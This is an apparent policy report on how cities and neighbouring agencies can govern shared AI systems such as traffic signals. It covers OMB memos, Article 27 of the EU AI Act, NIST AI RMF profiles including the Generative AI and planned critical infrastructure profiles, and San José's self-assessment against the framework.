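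Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following the minimum practices. M-25-21 appears to remain in force in December. The September order on "Super Intelligence" did not change existing agency documents, and the memo's schedule of compliance plans runs until 2036.

The newer memo may do more in one respect for people who depend on traffic signals. OMB previously attached the consultation duty to rights-impacting AI, but a signal program fits more naturally under the separate category of safety-impacting AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) explains that OMB has since merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI. OMB presumes that the safety-critical functions of traffic control systems are high-impact, so a federal agency that ran signals on its own land would have to let people comment, which it might have avoided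 under M-24-10.

Even so, M-25-21 doesn't clearly require consultation before launch. An agency must complete an impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact system. The assessment must include comments from an independent reviewer inside the agency and the signature of the person who accepts the risk, but it doesn't have to include feedback from the public. One of the ways OMB recommends collecting feedback is a "Tell Us About Your Experience" sheet, which makes most sense for people who have already used the system.

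Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the required practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The officer can also waive a practice that would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary.

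A deadline also doesn't guarantee careful work. Friedler and Selbst compared how two federal departments reported their AI under M-24-10. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 229 uses, 145 of which affected rights or safety. It obtained extensions for almost all of these, but the assessments it completed were thorough. For a model that predicts suicide risk among veterans, for example, staff wrote that performance was declining and that an update was in progress. The Department of Justice listed 240 uses, 140 of which affected rights or safety, and took no extensions. For every implemented use it had to assess, it gave the key risks as "None." These uses included ShotSpotter, an acoustic gunshot detection system with a well-known false-alert problem.

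Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while working at the White House, so the article's generally favorable view of the memos is unsurprising. But the comparison of the two departments is damaging to the memos, because both faced the same deadline and the one that nominally met it had apparently put less thought into the work. Friedler and Selbst conclude that the memos' effectiveness will depend on each administration's willingness to enforce them, public attention, and pressure from civil society.

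They also describe a Canadian alternative. A federal agency that wants to use AI answers a questionnaire, which produces a risk score. Higher scores bring stricter requirements and require more senior approval, up to the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB. The agency publishes the assessment, where other agencies can see it. This would help the county in the signal example learn of the city's plans, but the city still wouldn't have to consult the county.

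### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Of these rules, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty at a fixed point in the sequence. Under Article 27, public bodies and certain other organizations must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment describes which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, and what the organization will do if it does, including how it will handle complaints. The organization then notifies a national authority of the results.

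This duty requires an assessment, which an organization can complete without speaking to anyone affected. The Act's introductory recitals suggest that organizations could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society, but the article doesn't require it.

The duty in Article 27 also doesn't cover AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, where a smart city would most need it. *Governing What the EU AI Act Excludes* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) points out this gap and gives the example of a controller that adjusts green lights on a road while another system cuts power along the same route. Each system may comply with its own obligations, yet a resident harmed by the combination has no single authority to hold accountable. The same exclusion removes the resident's right to an explanation under Article 86. A European city could therefore have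 to carry out an assessment for software that decides who receives a public benefit, but not for software that controls traffic signals.

The Act is already in force, but its high-risk duties were not due to begin until August 2, 2026. According to Human x AI Europe's *Governing Urban AI from the Frontline* (2026), an agreement to simplify the Act moved that date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for those built into products. On that timetable, no city has to complete an Article 27 assessment yet. The account dates from May, so a city relying on the later dates should confirm them in the final legal text.

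### Approval stages for cities

A city can also set its own date for consulting people. In May 2026 the journal *Smart Cities* published a proposal for a "stage-gate" framework by Yigitcanlar and colleagues, of the Urban AI Hub at Queensland University of Technology. In product development, a stage-gate process requires a project to meet set criteria before it moves to the next stage. According to Human x AI Europe, the proposal divides a municipal AI project into planning, deployment and oversight, and includes ways for residents to take part in oversight.

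Human x AI Europe suggests that a city should answer three questions at every gate: who owns the system when it fails, how staff will detect a decline in its performance, and how they would reverse the deployment. A project without answers doesn't advance. In the signal program, the city couldn't switch on the new timings until somebody had written down how to restore the old ones. This is stricter than GOVERN, which calls for a policy on these matters but lets the city decide whether a missing answer should stop the project.

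The proposal is weaker on consultation. Human x AI Europe considers its methods for public participation underdeveloped and finds it unclear how a city of 50,000 people would involve residents in a decision about predictive policing or welfare eligibility. The checklist that accompanies this account has the same problem. Before procurement, the city documents the problem it wants to solve and appoints an owner. Channels for residents' feedback and complaints appear only under oversight, after the items on procurement, deployment and operation, so a city could complete every step before launch without consulting residents.

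The simplest fix is to require consultation at the first gate. Before the city invites bids for the signal program, the project's owner would have to show whom the team consulted, what those people said and what the team changed as a result. Those consulted would have to include the ambulance service and any other agency that relies on the junctions. The owner would do the same with the test results before launch, and again after six months of operation. A council can bind its own departments to conditions like these, as San Diego's did in its surveillance technology ordinance. It can't bind the county, which would have to agree separately to consult the city before changing its dispatch software.

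## Which profiles exist, and whether one covers cities

NIST lists no profile for smart cities or multi-agency deployments, but anyone can write one, including a city. A profile is the natural place to settle the many details GOVERN leaves open, such as when a city should consult the county about its traffic signals.

### The three kinds of profile

NIST, in *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), the sixth section of the framework, distinguishes three kinds.

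A *use-case profile* fits the framework to a specific setting or application, such as hiring or fair housing. A smart-city profile would probably be of this kind, but "smart city" covers so many applications that the profile might need separate chapters for traffic signals, parking and water pipes.

A *temporal profile* describes how people manage AI risk at one point in time. A current profile records what they do now, and a target profile sets out the outcomes they want. Comparing the two is likely to show gaps, which the organization ranks by its own needs and closes with an action plan. For the signal program, the current profile might record that only one engineer, who works on weekdays, knows how to switch back to fixed timers. The target might be to have someone who can do this available at any hour. The action plan would then be to train four more engineers and start an on-call schedule.

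A *cross-sectoral profile* covers models, applications or business processes used in many sectors, such as large language models, cloud services or purchasing. A profile for multi-agency deployments would fit best in this category, since hospitals, schools and police departments all share data with other public bodies.

The kinds of profile overlap, so a city's use-case profile for its signals could have a current and a target version. NIST also allows a temporal profile to describe a whole sector or an "application context," so a city and a county could write one profile of the signals they both depend on. Or each could write its own current profile and compare the two, which might show that each expects the other to call the vendor when the signals fail.

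### Who can write one

NIST doesn't prescribe a template for profiles, and it lets others write them. In the roadmap that accompanies the framework, NIST lists profiles among its top priorities and encourages organizations and individuals to produce them "jointly or independently." In a May 2025 fact sheet, issued after that January's change of administration, NIST (2025) again asked users to develop profiles.

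The word "jointly" is useful to a city and a county because most of GOVERN assumes a single organization. The roadmap also includes work on methods for developing reasonable risk tolerances, which could help two agencies that score the same ambulance delay differently. However, NIST's involvement in the roadmap depends partly on resources.

Writing a profile doesn't bring NIST's approval. On its *Use Cases* page, which collects examples of the framework in use, NIST warns that it does not validate or endorse any organization's approach. Like the framework itself, a city's profile would be binding only if a council or a contract made it so.

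NIST also uses the word "profile" in a narrower sense. *The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, an undated NIST slide deck, includes the example of a city government that applies the framework to all its AI tools. NIST calls this a "use case" and reserves "profiles" for entire sectors or technologies. By that definition, a document about one city's signals would be a use case, since a profile would have to cover cities in general. A city's work may therefore be listed under either name.

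### What a profile contains

NIST has no template for profiles, so Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote one. CSET talked to government agencies, an international organization, and several research and nonprofit groups. It borrowed some of the template's layout from cybersecurity profiles and a Defense Department guide to planning tests.

CSET's *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* is five pages of instructions to an author. The table applies them to the signal program.

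| Part | What the author writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | The essential points, in a couple of pages | Who can stop the program, and what happens next |
| Background | The profile's purpose and scope, and whether it is current or target | A target profile for 60 junctions that excludes the parking sensors |
| Intended audience | Who should read it, and who doesn't need to | Signal engineers, the responsible executive and ambulance dispatchers |
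| Management and schedule | Who has a stake, who decides, and what each stage of the system's life requires | The executive approves the launch after six weeks of tests |
| Priorities | How much each subcategory matters, to whom and when | Contingency planning (GOVERN 6.2) is a high priority for operators once the signals are running |
| Use cases | Worked examples, with reasons for choosing them | An ambulance crosses the city at rush hour |
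| Next steps | Plans to test the profile on its users and to update it | Two shifts of dispatchers try it out, and the city reviews it every year |

The part on priorities addresses the complaint that a department can't tell which of the framework's many actions to take first. CSET's example for the person who operates a system rates monitoring the system in operation as a high priority, measuring its performance before and during deployment as medium, and the rules for evaluations with human subjects as low. These ratings are CSET's own. Someone writing a profile could give each reader a different set, or simply mark each subcategory yes or no.

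The part on management and schedule is probably the most valuable for a multi-agency deployment. CSET asks the author to list the stakeholders who have no authority to make decisions, identify who can sign off on tasks and who can accept a risk, and state who decides at each stage. A city writing by itself would probably list the county ambulance service among the stakeholders without authority. The county might object, but it would at least see its position in writing before the signals changed. GOVERN does not require the city and county to discuss who has authority.

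### The Generative AI Profile

NIST has finished one profile, which is much longer and more detailed than CSET's template. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle as the Generative AI Profile, came out in July 2024. It is cross-sectoral and covers AI that produces text, images, audio, video and other content.

NIST begins with twelve risks that are unique to generative AI or that generative AI makes worse:

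| Risk | In plain words |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False statements in a confident tone |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorized use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from heavy use of computing power |
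| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups or languages, or outputs that are too much alike |
| Human-AI configuration | People who trust a system too much, avoid it without good reason or become attached to it |
| Information integrity | Easier production and spread of content that blurs fact and fiction |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack the AI itself |
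| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work, or exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults who did not consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody can trace or has checked properly |

Several of these would rarely concern a city's transportation department. NIST lets each organization choose what to measure based on its own system.

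The rest of the profile is mainly tables of suggested actions, one for each subcategory. Each action has a code. For example, GV-6.2-003 is the third action for GOVERN 6.2. NIST lists the risks that each action helps with beside it, and the relevant "AI actor tasks," which are kinds of work such as deployment, monitoring or procurement, at the foot of each table. Readers can look up actions by risk, or look up a subcategory to see which risks it covers.

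The profile lists 58 actions under 15 of GOVERN's 19 subcategories. Seventeen of them concern third parties (GOVERN 6), while only two concern outside feedback (GOVERN 5.1). This partly reflects how NIST wrote the profile. It worked with an open group of volunteers who concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents.

### One action, from risk to task

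The signal program doesn't generate content in this sense, so the profile doesn't apply to it. But suppose the same department buys an assistant built on a language model to read road crews' notes and draft public alerts about closures. The county's ambulance dispatchers also use these alerts.

If the vendor replaces the assistant's underlying model one night and the assistant leaves a closed bridge out of an alert the next morning, that is an example of value chain risk. NIST notes that generative systems often combine many components from different suppliers, which can make it hard to trace a fault to one of them.

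The relevant subcategory is GOVERN 6.2, on contingency plans for failures of third-party AI. Under GV-6.2-003, NIST suggests a response plan with six elements:

1. The plan matches the impacts that the organization identified in MAP 5.1. If the city wrote "delayed ambulance" there, the plan has to deal with one.
2. The relevant AI actors know about the plan. These would include the vendor and the staff who publish the alerts.
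3. Somebody owns each part of the response. The city might give the traffic operations manager the job of withdrawing a bad alert.
4. People rehearse it regularly. Twice a year, for example, a supervisor could remove a closure from a practice alert and time how long the staff take to notice.
5. The organization improves the plan after each incident.
6. Somebody checks it against the laws on data protection and on reporting breaches.

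Finally, the city has to assign the work. NIST lists four kinds of AI actor task for GOVERN 6.2: deployment, operation and monitoring, testing, and the work of third parties. The list doesn't include end users, although NIST includes them for some of the MAP subcategories. A city that followed the list literally could write a good plan and rehearse it with the vendor without telling the dispatchers, who are the end users.

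A city can use the risk labels to find actions, but it should also read the neighboring ones, because the labels can leave out a relevant risk. NIST links the response plan action, GV-6.2-003, to five risks, but confabulation isn't one of them. If the assistant had invented a detour instead of omitting a closure, the response plan would be just as useful, but someone looking up "confabulation" would find other actions, such as setting minimum performance thresholds before a go/no-go decision (GV-1.3-002).

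### What a city can take from it

The most useful material for a city is about buying AI, since most cities will buy generative AI from a vendor. NIST suggests contracts that assign liability for incidents, set response times for critical support, and let the buyer evaluate the vendor's processes. The buyer should also ask the vendor to disclose serious incidents. In the example, a clause requiring notice before any model change might have prevented the faulty alert.

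NIST is also more specific here than in the framework about what to record. An incident report could have nine fields, including the system, the date, the impacts and the stakeholders affected. An inventory entry could include known faults, who oversees the system, and which model and version it runs on. NIST also notes that organizations can fall back on manual processing when a system fails. For the closure alerts, this may mean that an employee types them.

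The profile also offers guidance on when to consult people. In an appendix, NIST describes focus groups, small user studies and surveys, which it says organizations more commonly use early in development. Their feedback can inform design, approval to deploy, maintenance or retirement. In MAP, NIST suggests that end users and operators take part in prototyping and testing, including in crisis scenarios. This is the closest the profile comes to the dispatchers' situation. A city could ask dispatchers to try the assistant during a simulated flood, well before it approves the launch.

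### What it leaves out

The profile has no actions for four GOVERN subcategories: training for staff and partners (2.2), executive responsibility (2.3), diverse teams (3.1), and incorporating adjudicated feedback into the design (5.2). NIST writes that it may add missing subcategories later and that the Playbook's advice applies in the meantime. The omission of 2.2 is unfortunate for multi-agency deployments, because "partners" in that subcategory would be the best fit for another public agency.

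NIST recognizes risks that extend beyond one organization. One is "algorithmic monoculture," in which many organizations rely on the same model and can therefore fail together. If the city and the county both bought assistants built on one model, neither assistant would be a safe backup for the other. NIST suggests that organizations consider monoculture when ranking their risks. To do that, each agency would first have to learn which model the other uses, most simply by exchanging inventories.

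Some GOVERN actions involve other organizations. NIST suggests telling downstream stakeholders about incidents, holding joint training events with third parties, and checking that organizations can share information about harm. None of the 58 actions covers how two public agencies would make a decision together. NIST wrote in 2024 that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents, and coordination was still on its list of unfinished work in November 2026.

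The profile is also limited by its age. It covers only risks for which there was evidence in mid-2024 and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Models have improved a lot since then, and many now work as agents that act on their own. An assistant that publishes alerts without an employee's approval needs tighter controls than one that only drafts them.

President Joe Biden ordered the profile in October 2023, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. That month, NIST's framework page still mentioned the order in its description of the profile. By June 2026, NIST had removed the mention but kept the profile.

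The revision of the framework could affect the profile more. The profile reprints each subcategory's wording above its actions, so if NIST renumbers or rewords the subcategories in the framework, the two documents will no longer match. The profile also discusses misinformation at length, which NIST has to remove from the framework, and it includes environmental harm. NIST's summary of its instructions mentions only the framework, so it isn't clear whether these parts of the profile will change.

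### Profiles by other organizations

The U.S. Department of State's *Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights* dates from July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP)*. The department analyzes how AI can affect human rights and recommends practices under each of the four functions, drawing on international human rights documents. A city could use the profile when deciding whether to buy cameras or gunshot detectors. But the department has moved it to an archive that it doesn't update. NIST linked to the profile in January 2025 but no longer mentioned it on the framework page in June 2026.

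Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have written two profiles. One covers general-purpose AI and foundation models, which are large models that companies adapt for many uses, and is mainly meant for the companies that build them. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes version 1.1 of this profile as the first annual update. Most of the profile doesn't apply directly to a city, but a city could ask a vendor whether the maker of the vendor's model follows it.

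The second Berkeley profile covers AI agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), it is 67 pages long and appeared in February 2026. Its six authors argue that model-centered approaches are inadequate for systems that make independent decisions and pursue sub-goals. It is therefore the most relevant of these profiles for a city that lets an assistant publish alerts or change signal timings without an employee's approval.

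The financial industry also has its own version of the framework. A city treasurer might find parts of it useful, but it isn't meant for public services such as traffic control.

The table lists the AI RMF profiles that NIST and others have published or planned, without the financial version.

| Profile | Author | Date or version | Most useful to a city for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | NIST | July 2024 | Buying and running chatbots and drafting tools |
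| Critical infrastructure | NIST | Concept note, April 2026 | Nothing yet, as NIST has still to develop the profile |
| AI and human rights | State Department | July 2024, archived | Deciding whether to use surveillance and similar tools |
| General-purpose AI | UC Berkeley researchers | Version 1.1 | Questioning vendors about their models |
| Agentic AI | UC Berkeley researchers | February 2026 | Controlling systems that act without approval |

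The Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596) adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a separate document about protecting computers and data, so despite its name it does not belong in the table. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 that covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. An AI system that controls traffic signals can be secure against hackers and still give one neighborhood longer waits than another, a problem that the AI RMF covers.

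### NIST's smart-city work

NIST began the Global City Teams Challenge in 2014 to bring cities together with companies and universities on shared technology projects. In 2022 it published SP 1900-206, a framework of performance indicators that can help a smart city judge whether a project is achieving its goals. The indicators don't specify who is accountable for an AI system, and they can't be a profile of the AI RMF because NIST released them before it.

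Similar names can mislead a searcher here too. OpenCommons' *Trustworthy Smart Cities through Risk Management* recommends the "NIST Risk Management Framework (RMF)" to cities, an older NIST process for managing security and privacy risks in information systems that has no connection to GOVERN. According to the guidance, risk management in a smart city needs coordination and commitment from all levels of government, and this applies equally well to AI.

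NIST has also considered local government as a setting for the AI RMF. In July 2023, six months after releasing the framework, NIST and Carnegie Mellon University's Block Center held a workshop at the university. Experts discussed possible use cases in financial services, labor, healthcare, local government and other sectors, according to the Block Center's *Operationalizing the NIST AI RMF*. NIST later posted at least one city's work on its website, a review in which San José compared its existing AI governance with the framework. This is a use case in NIST's narrower sense, because it concerns one city's own practices.

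### Whether a profile covers cities

As of early December 2026, there is no sign of an AI RMF profile for smart cities or multi-agency deployments. The best evidence is the June 2026 version of NIST's framework page, which names only the generative AI and critical infrastructure profiles. The menu on NIST's "Super intelligence" topic page, last modified on September 30, still listed the critical infrastructure profile as a concept note. A web search found no smart-city profile from anyone else.

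This evidence is stronger for NIST's own profiles than for outside profiles. The framework page isn't a complete list, as the State Department's profile shows. The NIST resource center has sections for use cases and for comparisons with other standards, but in July 2026 its menu of framework resources had no directory of outside profiles. A city could have published a profile on its own website without NIST linking to it.

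The evidence is weakest for multi-agency deployments, because such a profile has no obvious name. It might appear under "interagency," "regional" or "shared services," or in an appendix to a data-sharing agreement.

An official who wants to be more certain can read through the government entries among NIST's use cases and ask neighboring cities what they have written. The official can also check NIST's *Search Publications* under both "AI" and "SI." On December 1 its topic filters used the new term, "SI," but older documents such as the Generative AI Profile keep their original names.

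## The planned profile for critical infrastructure

NIST's planned profile for "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure" is the closest of its current projects to what a city needs. The US government counts policing, firefighting, water supply and transportation as critical infrastructure, so the profile could cover much of a city's AI. But so far NIST has published only a concept note, which is about making AI systems dependable. It contains nothing about consulting residents or about how several agencies should respond to the same failure.

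### What the concept note proposes

A concept note describes a document an agency intends to write, so that people can comment on its scope before there is a draft. On April 7, Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the plan for the profile in *Concept Note*, written for NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The note, about two pages long, lists aims and examples but no actions for an organization to take, and it doesn't mention GOVERN or the framework's other functions.

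The profile is meant for operators of critical infrastructure, such as an electric utility or a city water department. It would point them to risk management practices to consider when they use AI, and then help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. For example, a city might ask vendors for traffic signal software that returns to fixed timers within ten seconds of losing its connection, rather than just "reliable" software.

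Much of the note concerns operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and traffic signals. Sheh and Stanley give eight examples of AI that operators might use and list features that would make each one more trustworthy.

One example is an optimization system that can "degrade gracefully," meaning it loses performance gradually in bad conditions instead of stopping. It also alerts a human supervisor. If a camera failed at one of the city's 60 junctions, a signal program built this way could use last month's average traffic for that junction, keep adapting the signals at the other 59, and notify the engineer on duty.

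Robots and vehicles with "deterministic fail-safe controllers" are another example. A deterministic controller always gives the same output for the same input, and a fail-safe one puts the equipment into a safe state when something goes wrong. Traffic signals have had a simple version for decades. If a junction shows green in two conflicting directions, a separate device overrides the timing software and switches the signals to flashing red.

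The third example that fits a city is a monitoring system for plants and facilities. Its operators would watch for changes that take it outside its "verified regions of validity," the conditions in which testers have shown that it works. If the signal program had been tested only on ordinary traffic, a wildfire evacuation would be outside those conditions, and an engineer should know this before trusting the program's timings.

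Sheh and Stanley also want the profile to support rigorous testing, strengthen AI against attackers throughout its life, and make the supply chain more visible. They plan to account for old equipment, widely spread assets and limited resources. A city with two signal engineers and controllers from several decades faces all three. The profile should also suggest measurable steps for organizations with any level of AI expertise, which would help a small city more than a large utility.

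### Which city services it could cover

The note links to the list of sectors kept by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Department of Homeland Security agency that coordinates infrastructure protection. The list has 16 sectors, the same number that the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gave in March. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding the AI industry, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), but there is no sign that the government has done so.

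City services fall under several sectors. CISA's *Emergency Services Sector* lists city police departments, fire stations and town public works departments, and CISA's *Government Services and Facilities Sector* includes buildings that local governments own or lease. The table adds likely sectors for services those two pages don't mention.

| City or county service | Sector | How clear the fit is |
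|---|---|---|
| Police, fire, ambulances, 911 call centers | Emergency Services | CISA names them |
| Public works | Emergency Services | CISA names it |
| City hall, courthouses, and the cameras that protect them | Government Services and Facilities | CISA names them, or describes them closely |
| Public schools | Government Services and Facilities | CISA names them |
| Traffic signals and buses | Transportation Systems | Likely |
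| Water pipes and sewers | Water and Wastewater | Likely |
| Parking chatbot, software for benefit claims | None | Probably outside |

A service can belong to a critical infrastructure sector without being critical in the legal sense. By statute, critical infrastructure means systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. One mid-sized city's signals would probably not meet that test. The federal government's list of assets whose loss could be catastrophic for the country or a region had only 1,404 entries in May 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service.

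The government has also found the definition hard to apply. By 2006 an earlier database had grown to 77,069 assets, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco had entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City had entered subway stations separately.

CISA may rely less on sectors to define critical infrastructure in future. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, describes a move toward identifying the "crown jewels," the specific systems whose disruption would do the most damage. For example, a hospital's power supply might qualify, but a row of traffic signals might not.

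This uncertainty shouldn't matter much for the NIST profile. The profile will be voluntary, so a city can use it for its signals without proving that they are vital to the nation. The bigger problem for a smart city is that a profile about keeping physical services running is unlikely to cover software that handles benefit claims. That software, in the last row of the table, can also do serious harm.

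### What it leaves out for cities

Sheh and Stanley don't mention cities or local government. They invite "the broader community" to help write the profile, but their list of subjects it will cover doesn't include consulting the public about a particular AI system. An operator could presumably follow the whole profile without consulting the people who cross its junctions. GOVERN 5 would still apply, but the timing of consultation would remain open.

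The note mentions "cross-sector co-operation" as the purpose of shared definitions, but it has no plan for how organizations in two sectors would make a decision together. A city and a county seem to need that kind of co-operation. In the traffic signal example, the signals probably belong to the transportation sector and the county's ambulances to emergency services.

Shared definitions would still be useful. Suppose the city's engineers report that a junction is "degraded," meaning that its lights are running on fixed timers. A dispatcher could think the lights are out and send an ambulance by a longer route.

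However, a definition wouldn't settle whose safety takes priority. Flashing red is a sensible safe state for the city because drivers stop and take turns. It is worse for an ambulance crew because their device for turning the signals green no longer works at that junction. The county might prefer the signals to fall back on fixed timers wherever possible, even if that takes the city longer to set up. Someone has to choose between the two, but apart from shared definitions, the note discusses working with other organizations only in relation to the supply chain.

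One of the eight examples comes closer to coordination between organizations. Sheh and Stanley describe a digital twin, a computer model of a real system, that helps keep data centers running during emergencies "without overloading fragile utility infrastructure." A data center and the utility that supplies it usually have different owners, so this system would have to account for another organization's limits. A city and a county could ask NIST to treat their signals and ambulances the same way.

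Cities need such guidance more than they did two years ago. According to the Congressional Research Service, in March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended some of the arrangements that government and infrastructure operators had used to coordinate since 2006, and directed agencies to pass most of the work of managing infrastructure risk to the states. An executive order later that month called for state and local governments to take on more responsibility. The department proposed a replacement framework for coordination in July 2026 (Geller, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*, 2026). CISA's new strategic plan is unlikely to fill the gap on AI, which it covers only briefly (Geller, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*, 2026).

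### Progress since April

NIST does not appear to have published a draft in the eight months since the concept note. The project page, NIST's *Concept Note*, last updated on April 7, describes a mailing list and a planned Slack channel for a "community of interest" but gives no timetable. An April 13 notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) invites standards writers to join the community and suggest documents that the profile should match.

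Later NIST pages show no further step on the profile. On September 30, the page for the laboratory's AI program advertised a comment period on a separate framework for testing AI, but none on the profile. NIST also has a center for AI in critical infrastructure, which NIST (2026) mentioned in August when it joined the Genesis Mission, a national AI research program. That shows an interest in the subject but gives little indication of when the profile will appear.

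This evidence may be incomplete because NIST promises to send all significant announcements to the mailing list and plans to hold informal discussions on Slack. Members could have attended working sessions that were never mentioned on the public website. A full draft for public comment would be much harder to miss.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile gives some idea of how long the work might take. NIST (2026) planned a concept paper, two public workshops, a series of working sessions, an initial public draft, possibly a second draft, and a final version. That project is well ahead of the critical infrastructure profile. Its team held a workshop on the preliminary draft in January 2026 and received more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026).

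A cybersecurity profile for computer chip makers has moved more slowly. On December 2, NIST (2026) announced its second public draft, 22 months after the first, and planned more working sessions to settle outstanding issues. If the first draft of the infrastructure profile came out in early 2027 and the second took as long, the second would arrive in late 2028. NIST worked faster under a deadline, finishing the Generative AI Profile nine months after President Biden ordered it, but no such deadline is known for the infrastructure profile.

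The revision of the framework could delay the profile further. NIST has good reason to finish the revision first, so that the profile doesn't cite outdated subcategories, but it hasn't said whether it will.

### What infrastructure experts think is missing

A city that buys a signal program in 2027 will probably have to do it without the profile. *Load-Bearing*, a paper published on December 3 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gives reasons to worry about such delays (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026). It argues that operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against its risks, and that few guardrails have emerged. It compares the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle to control.

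They give three main reasons why AI makes infrastructure more fragile. AI depends on power, water and telecommunications, which increasingly depend on AI, so a failure in either can spread to the other. A handful of companies supply much of the technology. And as AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in or reverse course.

The last of these is a problem for the concept note's idea of graceful degradation. The safety of a signal program that alerts a supervisor depends on how well the supervisor can respond. If the city stops employing people who can time signals by hand, the supervisor may be able to do little more than call the vendor.

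Dependence on a few companies could also make agencies fail together, for example if the city's signal program and the county's dispatch software ran on the same cloud service. In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI to check that one failed component doesn't bring down the rest. Sheh and Stanley also propose rigorous testing but don't mention a test that spans several operators. Without one, the city and county could each pass their own tests and still fail together.

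Pendleton and colleagues want people to act before changing course becomes too expensive. The concern is plausible for a city, which may sign a contract for five years or more. Their claim that few guardrails exist is close to right for local infrastructure, since neither NIST's framework nor OMB's rules for federal agencies obliges a city to do anything. As a general claim it is broad, because both are guardrails of a kind.

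An industry group reached a similar conclusion in November. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. It argues that keeping services running should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. The report is mainly about attackers who use AI against industrial equipment, so it is less relevant to a city whose own software makes a mistake.

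### Whether one profile can serve every sector

NIST plans a single profile for "all critical infrastructure sectors," and there are good arguments for this. A water utility and a railway can buy AI from the same supplier and need many of the same tests. Sectors also depend on each other, and separate profiles could easily define the same terms differently.

Other work suggests that a general profile won't be enough. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has written its own framework for examiners evaluating banks' AI. It covers credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, and includes an example of how to sort systems into risk tiers. A bank examiner would find little help in advice about fail-safe controllers.

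NIST combines the two approaches in cybersecurity. It has a general manufacturing profile and is writing one for chip makers alongside it. After comments on the first version, NIST refined the relationship between the two profiles in the new draft. A profile for cities could supplement the infrastructure profile in the same way.

Cities have more to gain from a single profile than banks do, because a bank belongs mostly to one sector while a city works in at least four. With separate profiles, city staff would have to reconcile at least four documents before writing a policy. Even with a single profile, a city would still need a supplement on consulting residents and sharing decisions with other governments, two tasks that are not specific to any sector.

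The best time to ask for one is before NIST starts drafting. The topics in its request for input include governance challenges unique to AI in infrastructure and gaps in practical guidance. The city and the county could jointly submit the signal program as a use case and describe the decisions that neither can make alone.

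## How San José measured itself against the framework

Cities can use the framework before NIST publishes its infrastructure profile. San José, California, graded its AI governance on each of the framework's 72 subcategories. The city wrote in its review that the framework helped it see where its AI program needed to grow. It also planned to develop practices that other cities and state agencies could copy, because federal and state laws were lagging behind the technology.

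The review is undated. It recommends a citywide AI policy, which the city adopted in June 2024, so staff must have written the review in the year and a half after NIST released the framework.

San José had 971,233 residents in July 2022. Its information technology department already had someone in charge of AI governance, with a working group and an advisory task force on digital privacy. Staff reviewed every technology purchase, assessed the impact of the riskier ones, and kept an online register of approved systems that affect the public.

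### The scores

The framework has no rating scale, so San José used its own:

- 1: the city has taken no action yet
- 2: it is setting up, or has made early progress
- 3: the practice is fully established and in operation
- 4: the practice is established and constantly improving

The city published an average for each function. Multiplying each average by the number of subcategories gives an overall figure, which the city didn't calculate.

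| Function | Subcategories | Average grade | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | 19 | 2.3 | 43.7 |
| MANAGE | 13 | 2.3 | 29.9 |
| MAP | 18 | 2.8 | 50.4 |
| MEASURE | 22 | 1.7 | 37.4 |
| All | 72 | 2.2 | 161.4 |

An overall grade of 2.2 means that San José was, on average, slightly past early progress, but the average gives little information about any particular practice. A GOVERN score of 2.3 could come from thirteen grades of 2 and six of 3, if the city was making steady progress, or from eleven grades of 1 and eight of 4, if it did some things very well and hadn't started on most of the others.

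San José's average grade for MEASURE was so low that, if the city gave only whole-number grades, at least six of the 22 subcategories must have received a 1. A 1 meant that the city had taken no action on that outcome for testing and tracking AI risks.

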